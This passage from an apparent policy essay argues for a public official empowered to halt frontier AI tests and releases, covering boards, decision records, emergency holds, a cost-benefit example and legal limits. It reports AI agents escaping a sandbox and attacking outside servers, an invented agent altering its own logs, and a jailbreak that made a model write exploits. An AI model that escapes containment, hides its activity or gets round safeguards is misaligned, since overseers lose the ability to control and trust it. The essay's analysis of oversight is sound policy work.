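The board would be less useful once it had given its approval. It might well have approved OpenAI's hacking tests in advance, and letting them continue in June required no new decision. Stix and colleagues partly address this by giving the board daily reviews of how staff and AI systems use a model, and software that locks out anyone who breaks the limits. They also concede that an outside board is only as strong as its protection from being overruled or disbanded, and cite the example of OpenAI's board in 2023.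 Government members would have the same problem unless a law protected their seats.

Rosenbacke and colleagues start from the individual who makes the decision. Before the decision takes effect, the company would record who made it, who supplied the evidence, who objected, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary without the objectors' names, so that junior staff could object safely.

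The record would also cover smaller decisions, such as which incidents staff classed as minor. Somebody at OpenAI would have had to sign the decision on 27 June to let the test run. This might have made them look harder at the alert, or they might have signed and made the same mistake. Rosenbacke and colleagues worry that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, so they want reviewers to judge how someone made a decision rather than how it turned out. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review, so they have an interest in companies adopting it.

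Their supervisor could stop a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them

The list is short enough for a company to know in advance when it might face an order. The last item would have covered OpenAI's agents, but only after someone realised they had got out.

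That person might be an embedded assessor. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the company and the assessor agree beforehand on which concerns are serious enough to take to a public body, such as imminent threats to safety or possible breaches of the law. The assessor would then send officials a largely unredacted report. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies may be less willing to invite assessors who can do this. That reluctance is a good reason to require it by law.

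Less urgent concerns would still go through a senior employee and then the board, and Rosenbacke and colleagues want a time limit on each step. Even with a limit of two days per step, a concern could take four days to reach an official. An assessor who sees agents attacking someone else's servers should therefore be able to phone the representative immediately and tell the senior employee and the board afterwards.

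### What the office needs

Much of the preparation has to happen before the emergency, because a security clearance can take months and lawyers can spend weeks arguing about access. Charnock and colleagues recommend settling in advance which systems, staff and documents an assessor can see, and how they can ask for more. A representative needs the same agreement, plus a working login and the phone numbers of the people who can shut systems down.

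The representative also needs technical staff who do not work for the company. NASA has a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check software that could endanger astronauts. Rosenbacke and colleagues want their supervisor to have the same independence in staff, management and budget, and want a waiting period before anyone on the supervisor's team can take a job at the company. They admit that the supervisor would still depend on the company for access and for some of the expertise needed to understand what it sees.

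The written mandate should set out what the official may order and how much evidence each order requires. The company should never need the official's consent to stop a test or switch off a model, since it may need to do so in minutes. Consent should apply to starting something or restarting it after a failure, such as OpenAI's restart after the outage of 4 July.

Any order to stop should expire. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, with a fast right of appeal. A deadline forces the official to learn more during the stop, because the original suspicion alone should not justify an extension. It also limits the damage if the official is wrong or has political motives.

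They also want the supervisor to record decisions not to act, and someone else to review them. Their example is FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years. It used many of its powers but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. If reviewers looked only at the orders an official had given, the official could best protect their career by giving none. Lord Donaldson's rule about silence in salvage guards against the same temptation.

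### Plans and rehearsals

In an emergency, the official needs to know who will act, as well as what their mandate allows. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies and governments write disaster resilience plans together, setting out who has which powers and where they can contain a problem. A government agency would hold the plan, investigate the cause of any incident and request repairs.

China already has a general system that it could adapt. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines for companies that offer generative AI, issued that September, divide the work into four phases:

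1. prevention and preparedness
2. monitoring and early warning
3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction

The guidelines also set four levels of severity. But Zhang and colleagues find that China's current rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that measures to prevent a catastrophe during research and development are still underdeveloped. They recommend that developers commit in advance to specific safety measures for each dangerous capability.

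Plans also need practice. Stix and colleagues want companies to hold incident response exercises before giving staff access to a new internal model. Rosenbacke and colleagues distrust any power to stop that hasn't been tested, and want companies that have never used or tested theirs to say so publicly. They also suggest counting how many decisions changed after someone objected. This may be more informative than the number of stops, since a company with many stops could have either a vigilant supervisor or poor controls.

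A crisis simulation should also measure how long people take to recognise a crisis. At OpenAI this took about two months, from the first sightings in May to an audit in July. An exercise could scatter the message board, the June alert and the July outage among hundreds of harmless warnings, then time how long staff take to connect the three. An exercise that began by announcing that a model had escaped would skip this step, which OpenAI got wrong.

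### Sixty hours at an invented company

Suppose a developer plans to release a model at 8 a.m. on Wednesday. At 8 p.m. on Tuesday, an embedded assessor sees something odd.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The assessor finds that an agent has altered the log of its own activity. The company's safety case claimed that agents could not do this, so the trigger applies. The assessor phones the representative. |
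| 1 | The representative logs in on a laptop that the company supplied months ago. Two technical staff start reading the logs. |
| 3 | The head of releases, who is the named decision owner, wants to release on time and watch the model closely. She suspects the logging software and puts the chance of a dangerous fault in the model at 0.2 per cent. The assessor puts it at 2 per cent. |
| 6 | The representative asks both of them what would change their minds. They name the same test, which takes 48 hours and would catch 60 per cent of dangerous faults. |
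| 10 | The representative's staff find another altered log, on a machine that runs different logging software. |
| 11 | The representative orders a 48-hour hold, to begin at the planned release time, and writes down the reasons. The company appeals. |
| 17 | An appeal panel upholds the order, mainly because of the second log. |
| 60 | The hold expires. The test has found nothing, and the company may release the model unless the independent body extends the hold. |

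California's law might have required a report about the altered logs, since they could be evidence of a model deceiving its developer. But the deadline would have been two weeks after the release.

The hold costs the public $200 million, because people have to wait for a useful model. A dangerous fault would cause $50 billion of harm. If finding a fault prevents all of that harm, the hold averts an expected

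0.02 × 0.6 × $50 billion = $600 million, on the assessor's estimate

0.002 × 0.6 × $50 billion = $60 million, on the company's estimate

The assessor's figure makes the hold worth $400 million more than it costs, while the company's makes it a waste of $140 million. The two sides agree about the cost of waiting and the size of the harm. They disagree only about the probability, and that is enough to reverse the decision. The hold breaks even when the chance of a fault is

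$200 million ÷ (0.6 × $50 billion) ≈ 0.67 per cent

Differences in values would have to be more than about threefold to matter as much, because smaller ones would not change either person's decision. If the head of releases thought the harm was twice as bad, the hold would avert $120 million on her estimate of the probability, and she would still release the model. If the assessor thought the delay cost twice as much, he would still hold it. But the difference could be larger than threefold. Someone who counted a catastrophe as four times worse than its dollar cost would want the hold even at a probability of 0.2 per cent.

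The representative does not have to decide which estimate is right, because uncertainty is often reason enough to wait when the delay is short and the possible harm is huge. Giving both estimates equal weight produces a probability of 1.1 per cent, and the hold then averts $330 million in expected harm. The hold is worthwhile if there is more than about a one in four chance that the assessor's figure is right.

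This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone could win a hold by naming a frightening number. If the assessor had said 20 per cent, a hold would have been justified even if the representative saw only about a 2 per cent chance that the figure was right. The representative should therefore ask for evidence that the other side can check, such as the second altered log, which made the company's explanation less likely.

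The calculation also helps with the decision at hour 60. A clean result is reassuring, but the test misses 40 per cent of faults. If the chance was 2 per cent beforehand, it is now

(0.02 × 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.02 × 0.6) ≈ 0.81 per cent

If a different test could catch 60 per cent of the remaining faults, another 48-hour hold would avert about $243 million of expected harm, slightly more than the hold would cost. Repeating the same test might catch nothing new, which would make the extension a waste. After two clean results from independent tests, a third hold would avert only about $98 million, so the company should release the model.

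The company might want to release it sooner anyway, because its own calculation would leave out the harm to other people.

### Delay, leaks and hidden bad news

Companies will object that an official slows everything down. The mandate can set a deadline for the official too, so that the company may go ahead if it has received no order by the planned time. The representative in the example had 12 hours. A company could abuse this rule by overwhelming the official with documents the night before a release, so the time limit should start only when the official has the information they asked for.

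A hold may also just let a rival release first. Two days probably would not matter much, but several months could. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a contract allowing outsiders to stop training or releases should take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed it. That would reduce the disadvantage of signing first, although one reluctant company could delay the arrangement. A law would apply to every company in one country but not to their foreign competitors.

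Leaks matter more once a developer sells shares to the public, because people could trade on advance news of a hold. Hackers might also learn from it where a model was weak. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors use company devices, that the company log what they open, and that it restrict copies taken off the premises. A representative could accept the same limits, as long as the company could not use them to see what the representative planned to do. The law should also ban the representative's staff from trading shares in AI companies.

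California already exempts incident reports from its public records law, and only people who need the information can see reports about internal use. But secrecy also protects officials from criticism. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let the contents of a record stay secret when necessary, but never its existence. If the same rule applied to a hold, the public would learn that the representative had intervened, even if the reasons came out much later.

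Stopping companies from hiding bad news is harder. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $100 million in delays, and a hidden incident has a one in five chance of coming out. Hiding the incident then saves money on average unless the penalty for being caught is more than $500 million. SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation. Lost customers and lawsuits would add to the cost of being caught, but a company in the middle of a share sale might still take the risk.

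Higher penalties for concealment would help, especially if honest reporting carried little risk. The EU's code reduces that risk somewhat by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Officials could also visit without warning, as international nuclear inspectors do. Surprise visits are harder at an AI company, where even a friendly visitor may need vetting and a supervised device, but a representative's staff would already have both.

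The representative should also have sources other than the company's managers. California's reporting portal is open to the public as well as to developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Employees are likely to know more than the public, but late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees it protects as whistleblowers, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer outside that group who noticed an altered log could still report it, but would have less protection against losing their job.

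A company can also avoid bad news by not looking for it. Reporting rules do little about this, because a company can't report an incident it never discovered. A required safety case would make this harder, since the company would have to show its test results before using the model, and the representative could reject untested claims.

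## Who appoints the representative, and in whose name

A representative who rejects a safety case or orders a hold uses power on behalf of millions of people, most of whom will never have heard of the office. Both the company and the public are entitled to ask what gives this person the right to speak for the public.

### Three grounds for speaking for the public

A representative's claim to act for the public could rest on legal authority, which means that a valid law allows the official to give the order. It could also rest on democratic accountability, which means that the people affected can find out what the official did and can replace or overrule the official, usually through someone they elect. A third possible basis is competence, because an official who keeps misjudging danger serves the public badly even if lawfully appointed.

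These grounds can conflict. METR's assessors may understand a model better than anyone in government, but nobody elected them and no law lets them stop a test. A cabinet secretary has legal powers and answers to an elected president, but may know nothing about hacking. Strengthening one ground can also weaken another. For example, a law that protects officials from dismissal frees them to follow the evidence, but also makes it harder to remove one who ignores it.

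Accountability is also complicated because serving people's interests can mean going against their wishes. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a member of parliament owed them his judgement and should not sacrifice it to their opinion. A representative in a company crisis has to work roughly this way, since nobody can hold a vote overnight about an altered log. But the public can set priorities beforehand and judge the results afterwards.

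The public's priorities may differ from the government's. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites polls in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63 per cent favoured a pause in development and data centre construction. In another poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. President Trump threatened the developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down. An official he appointed would have authority derived from an election, but could still act against the views of most people polled. Polls also give a weak mandate, however, because pollsters rarely ask people what they would give up for a pause.

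### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already stopped a frontier model once. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

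The government did not publish the letter, but Reuters obtained a copy. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, relayed the stated reason, which was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the underlying problem narrow and had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

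The problem was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same. Spencer Fane mentions an open letter in which over 80 cybersecurity executives argued that the government was exaggerating the danger.

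None of these parties was neutral. Anthropic wanted its products back, and some of the executives may have wanted to keep using them. Amazon competes with Anthropic but has also invested billions of dollars in it, so its motives are hard to determine.

Access returned on 1 July, or 30 June by Rasser's account. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and work with the government on how it releases models. It also agreed to give officials access to frontier models before release, share information about jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for joint research. A new safety filter blocked the jailbreak in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called it "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, although Spencer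 Fane describes its assessment as independent validation. CAISI was also assessing the new filter, not whether the original danger had justified the shutdown.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, but he set no criteria for doing so. On 3 August, senators including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner asked the administration to explain within 30 days what standards and legal powers it was using, which agencies made the decisions and how a company could challenge them. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk, and how they would avoid driving customers to Chinese models. A representative's mandate would have to cover most of the same questions.

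The order had a doubtful legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department often does this with chip exports to China, but had never done it so broadly. Rasser points out that when a foreigner uses a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, so it is unclear whether this counts as an export.

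Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June. It relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before claiming a power of great economic or political importance. The doctrine had been central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers.

The episode did little better on accountability. A member of an elected president's cabinet made the decision, but voters learned his reasons from a leak. The public never saw enough evidence to judge competence.

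### Would a standing representative have done better?

Rasser's proposal comes close to describing a public representative. Congress would create a security review agency that examined each frontier model for 30 days before release. If someone reported an acute threat after release, the agency would check the claim within 72 hours and could then impose a temporary order. The agency would have to publish a written determination within 30 days, or the order would lapse.

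Three days is a short time to study a model, but the agency would already know what the model could normally do and would only have to check one claim. It could have run Amazon's jailbreak on Fable 5 and then tried to get the same results from older models. Rasser also wants remedies that match the danger:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A repair and closer monitoring |
| Moderate help to people misusing the model | Conditions on its use, narrower access and fuller records |
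| A dangerous ability with safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions and required repairs |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

The first remedy resembles what eventually happened. If Anthropic could have built its new filter while the models stayed online with closer monitoring, a milder order would have achieved almost everything the 18-day shutdown did.

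But the government already had experts at CAISI, which was part of Lutnick's own department, had carried out more than 40 evaluations and had a testing agreement with Anthropic. It is unclear whether anyone there checked Amazon's claim before Lutnick sent the letter. Cabinet secretaries could likewise consult a standing representative only when it suited them, unless the law also stopped them from using export controls in this way.

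A representative could also make such power too easy to use. In June the government had to stretch an old statute, which invited a lawsuit and an awkward letter from the Senate. Clear authority to stop a model would remove some of those obstacles, whether the order was good or bad.

The invented 48-hour hold described earlier gives a rough idea of the trade-off. It cost the public $200 million and averted $600 million of expected harm on the assessor's estimate, a net gain of $400 million. A hold with no good reason behind it would just lose the $200 million. If a fraction *q* of the extra holds were justified, they would do more good than harm overall when

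$400 million × *q* > $200 million × (1 − *q*), or *q* > 1/3

That is a fairly low threshold for a two-day hold. At the same daily rate, an 18-day shutdown would cost $1.8 billion, three times the harm it averted, so it would not be worthwhile even on the assessor's estimate. The case for an office with ready-made powers therefore depends on its orders being short.

In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. Some people suspected that the June order was retaliation. Rasser's argument does not depend on that suspicion, but the suspicion is a good reason to care about who appoints the official.

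### Five bodies that could make the appointment

| Appointing body | Legal authority | Accountability | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government department | Some exists, but it fits AI poorly | Through the president, who can dismiss its head | CAISI has experts but few staff |
| Independent agency | Needs a new law | Through Congress and the courts | Would take time to build |
| Industry-funded body | Borrowed from the agency that supervises it | Indirect | Probably the easiest to staff |
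| State attorneys general | State law, including charity law | Usually direct election | Mostly legal |
| Citizens' panel | None without a new law | Its members resemble the public, but voters cannot remove them | Depends on expert advice |

**A department** could appoint someone soonest. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes building on CAISI, whose director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. The most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, but the centre could only recommend changes, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation ran late. On the five-step scale, CAISI would observe and speak. It is odd that each company would keep the final say over its own releases, since OpenAI argues in the same document that democratic governments must set the rules and that no single company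 should decide the pace of AI.

Anthropic protested the June order to suspend access to Fable 5, but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set by statute, according to Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026).

CAISI would need to be much larger to do either job. It has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. The commerce secretary can also dismiss its leaders at will, so a representative from CAISI who found Amazon's claim unconvincing would have had to say so to the person who wanted to act on it.

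**An independent agency** is meant to solve that problem. Rasser would give its leaders fixed, staggered terms and protect its budget, about $100 million a year in existing proposals. Congress's auditors would review its work, and the agency would expire unless Congress periodically renewed it. In principle, this is the best design for an official who may have to contradict both a company and a president, but its independence depends on how far the courts let Congress protect officials from dismissal.

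**An industry-funded body** has had the most influential supporters. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one on 14 July 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation funded by the American brokerage firms it oversees, and it is supervised by the SEC, the federal markets regulator. Hassabis's proposed body would test models for dangerous abilities for up to 30 days before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, and later as a condition of releasing models in the United States.

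Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Bessent had helped develop. The new regulator would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's version of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, praised Hassabis's idea.

Such a body could pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models, but they would be judging the companies that paid them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare this to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose securities they rated and lost the public's trust in 2008. FINRA addresses this conflict by having more public governors than industry ones on its board. But the public governors' interests can change over time, and the board can drift from the public's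 priorities.

Nguyen and colleagues would separate funding from evaluation. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, neutral funders would pay for writing the standards, and public-interest institutions would do the testing. Companies would also have to commit funding and access together for several years, including access to internal-only models. Access to those models matters most for a crisis, because a review limited to upcoming releases would have missed OpenAI's escaped agents.

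OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have started building their own self-regulatory body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing and incident reports. Austin objects that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it, and the AI companies' body has no equivalent overseer. Without one, a representative appointed by that body would speak for the industry.

Dean Ball (2025) proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the government authorise several competing private bodies. Developers that opted in and met a body's standards would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The bodies would oversee the whole company, including models for internal use. Competition could tempt them to go easy on developers, so Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. A developer that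 could change supervisors would have less reason to fear a representative's refusal.

**State attorneys general** have a clearer electoral mandate than the other candidates, and a president cannot dismiss them. Two of them, in California and Delaware, already hold OpenAI to its restructuring commitments. But Congress could take away some of their powers, and a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would override state laws on frontier AI safety for three years. The voters of California and Delaware also have no special claim to decide for everyone else.

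**A citizens' panel** would involve the public directly. Organisers usually choose members to resemble the population, give them time with experts and ask for recommendations. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) lists recent panels on AI in Snohomish County, Washington state, and in Utah. Rose wants the public to define values and priorities, and experts to turn them into technical decisions. He argues that involving people also builds trust, and cites Taiwan, where trust in government rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020. That rise probably had several causes, since Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and handled the start of the pandemic well.

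Months before a crisis, a panel of strangers could propose how much worse than its dollar cost a catastrophe should count, though it could not assemble at 11 p.m. to judge a model's logs. Engineers have no special authority on that question. Rose does not discuss using a panel in advance this way. In the invented release crisis, the head of releases would have wanted a hold if she had counted a catastrophe as four times worse than its dollar cost. Lawmakers could approve the panel's figure, and the representative could then apply it to whatever probability the evidence supported. A second panel could review past decisions, including decisions to do nothing.

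### What the White House Accord requires

The administration chose something much lighter in September. On the 29th, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
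2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the teams and auditors and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, while Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

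It originally had no deadlines either. On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

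These measures could catch problems. A team that checked whether monitoring worked might have noticed that OpenAI's monitors were not running on its hacking tests. But none of the people involved would be a public representative, because no public body appoints them or can dismiss them. The company employs the internal team, hires the auditor and can presumably replace either, and the committee's members are company directors.

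The people who do hold public office are on the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Trump named its leaders on 4 October (Ruberry (2026), *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His vice chairs are Scott Kupor, defence undersecretary Emil Michael and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson. The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until about 12 February, to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models (Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

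Michael's assignment comes closest to a representative's work. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that he is to build a system through which developers give the government early warning of breaches, jailbreaks and similar problems. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". If the system works, officials could learn of the next escape from the developer rather than its victim. They would still have no agreed role in the company's decisions, and Michael would be an awkward choice to fill one because earlier in 2026 he publicly called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex".

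### Can a government speak for outsiders?

A government has several interests of its own in AI companies. It buys their models, may come to own their shares and wants credit for beating China. As a customer, Michael's department was in a dispute with Anthropic. Ferguson's agency is investigating several of the companies that signed the accord while he helps lead the task force that deals with them. Austin sees another source of pressure in the accord, which approves regular safety meetings between the companies. These meetings could raise problems under competition law, so the administration can permit cooperation it likes and threaten to prosecute a joint slowdown.

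A law could reduce these conflicts by keeping the representative out of any department that buys AI, negotiates public stakes or investigates the companies, but it couldn't stop a president from caring about the stock market. The company's insiders also have conflicts, which usually push them toward release. An official with different conflicts can still be a useful check, as long as the company can appeal orders that seem politically motivated.

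The other danger is capture by the companies. Bank examiners sometimes came to see problems the way their banks did, and AI developers have more ways to gain that kind of influence. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, nearly 30 companies can place about 1,000 employees in federal departments for two years each under a programme called the US Tech Force, and most of those companies have donated directly or indirectly to Trump. But banning people with industry experience would leave the office unable to understand the models. Nguyen and colleagues want to train evaluators as a separate profession, with careers that do not lead to a job at a developer. That would help in the long run, but the office would need experts from its first day.

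Rasser answers that the present system is already captured, because a rival's private report to a cabinet secretary set off the June shutdown. He claims that a statutory agency would carry strictly less risk, which goes too far because a permanent office also gives every lobbyist a lasting target. His better point is that an agency with written findings and several competing evaluators would leave a record, which would make capture easier to spot.

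Secrecy threatens that advantage. Publishing how a jailbreak works would help attackers, and some of the evidence may be classified. But the June letter kept even the general reason from the public, and people outside the government can't hold an official accountable if they can't read the official's reasons. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding in advance who receives what, with ratings going to the public, detailed findings to the company, and the most dangerous details to people with security clearances. Courts and congressional committees can also examine classified material in private. For a short hold, the public could reasonably wait for the explanation if the law set a date for it.

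The question of whom the representative acts for is harder to answer for people abroad. They cannot vote in American elections and generally have no rights under the US Constitution, but a model's failures can affect them just as easily. The June order was meant to exclude them, and they had no part in the decision.

The earlier model of a company's incentives also applies to a country. Suppose a release would bring the world $600 million of benefits and $1 billion of expected harm. Americans would get half the benefits, since the developer is American, but suffer only a quarter of the harm. An official who counted only Americans would weigh a gain of $300 million against a loss of $250 million and allow the release, even though the world as a whole would lose $400 million.

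Congress could tell the representative to count harm to foreigners equally, but an official who did so at voters' expense might soon be removed. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments on the new standards body. Rasser proposes a more modest first step, in which governments recognise each other's security evaluations. Allies might welcome either proposal because most of the frontier models they use are American, and they cannot examine those models as closely on their own. Neither proposal would do much for countries outside the alliance, and a seat on a standards body would not give allies a say in a crisis. An agreement to phone foreign counterparts during the first hours of an emergency would be easier to reach and might prevent more harm.

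### What the US Constitution allows

The Constitution limits who can appoint a representative with real power. The president must appoint, with the Senate's consent, anyone who exercises significant federal authority in a continuing office. For less senior posts, Congress can allow the president alone, a court or the head of a department to make the appointment. A citizens' panel or a group of companies could suggest names for a federal representative who gives orders, but could not appoint one. An official who only observed and advised would face fewer restrictions.

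**Removal.** In 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*, the Supreme Court let Congress protect FTC members from dismissal without good cause. It has since narrowed that protection. In 2020 it ruled that the president must be able to remove the single head of a powerful consumer finance agency at will, and in 2025 it let Trump keep two members of other agencies out of office while they challenged their dismissals. Trump had also fired an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, and in *Trump v. Slaughter*, argued in December 2025, his administration asked the Court to overturn the 1935 precedent. The office's designers should therefore plan for a president who can dismiss its head. People would still have protection after a dismissal if the office had to publish its reasons, its orders expired automatically and courts heard appeals quickly.

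An industry-funded body raises a related problem, because private parties may not exercise government power without supervision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the decision. In 2025 the Supreme Court accepted a private corporation's role in running a telephone subsidy because a federal agency kept the final say. An AI body modeled on FINRA could therefore test a model overnight and recommend a halt, but a government official should sign the order.

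Due process normally requires the government to give a company notice and a hearing before taking away something valuable, but the government can act first in an emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop a mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger, with a prompt hearing afterwards. This is the most encouraging precedent for a representative with power to order a short halt. It also suggests that the June order's greatest weakness was that Anthropic had no clear way to contest the evidence after the 90 minutes' notice.

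The government must pay when it takes private property for public use. A two-day hold would rarely count as a taking. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that even a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and that the answer depended on circumstances such as the owner's losses and reasonable expectations. Stationing an official inside a company is less straightforward. In *Cedar Point Nursery* (2021), the Court found a taking where California had given union organisers a right to enter farms, but said the government can generally require access for inspections as a condition of a permit. A law that tied the representative's access to a licence for frontier training would therefore be safer than one that simply let officials in.

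Some federal courts have treated computer code as speech, and the First Amendment sets an especially high bar for orders that stop speech before anyone hears it. It is less clear that a model's answers are anyone's speech. An order based on a model's ability to break into computers would be much easier to defend than one based on its political opinions. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not use their regulatory powers to pressure others into punishing views the officials dislike. The government also may not punish a company for criticising it, so if Anthropic could prove that the June order was retaliation for what it had said about military uses of AI, the order would be unlawful even if the Commerce Department had the power to issue it.
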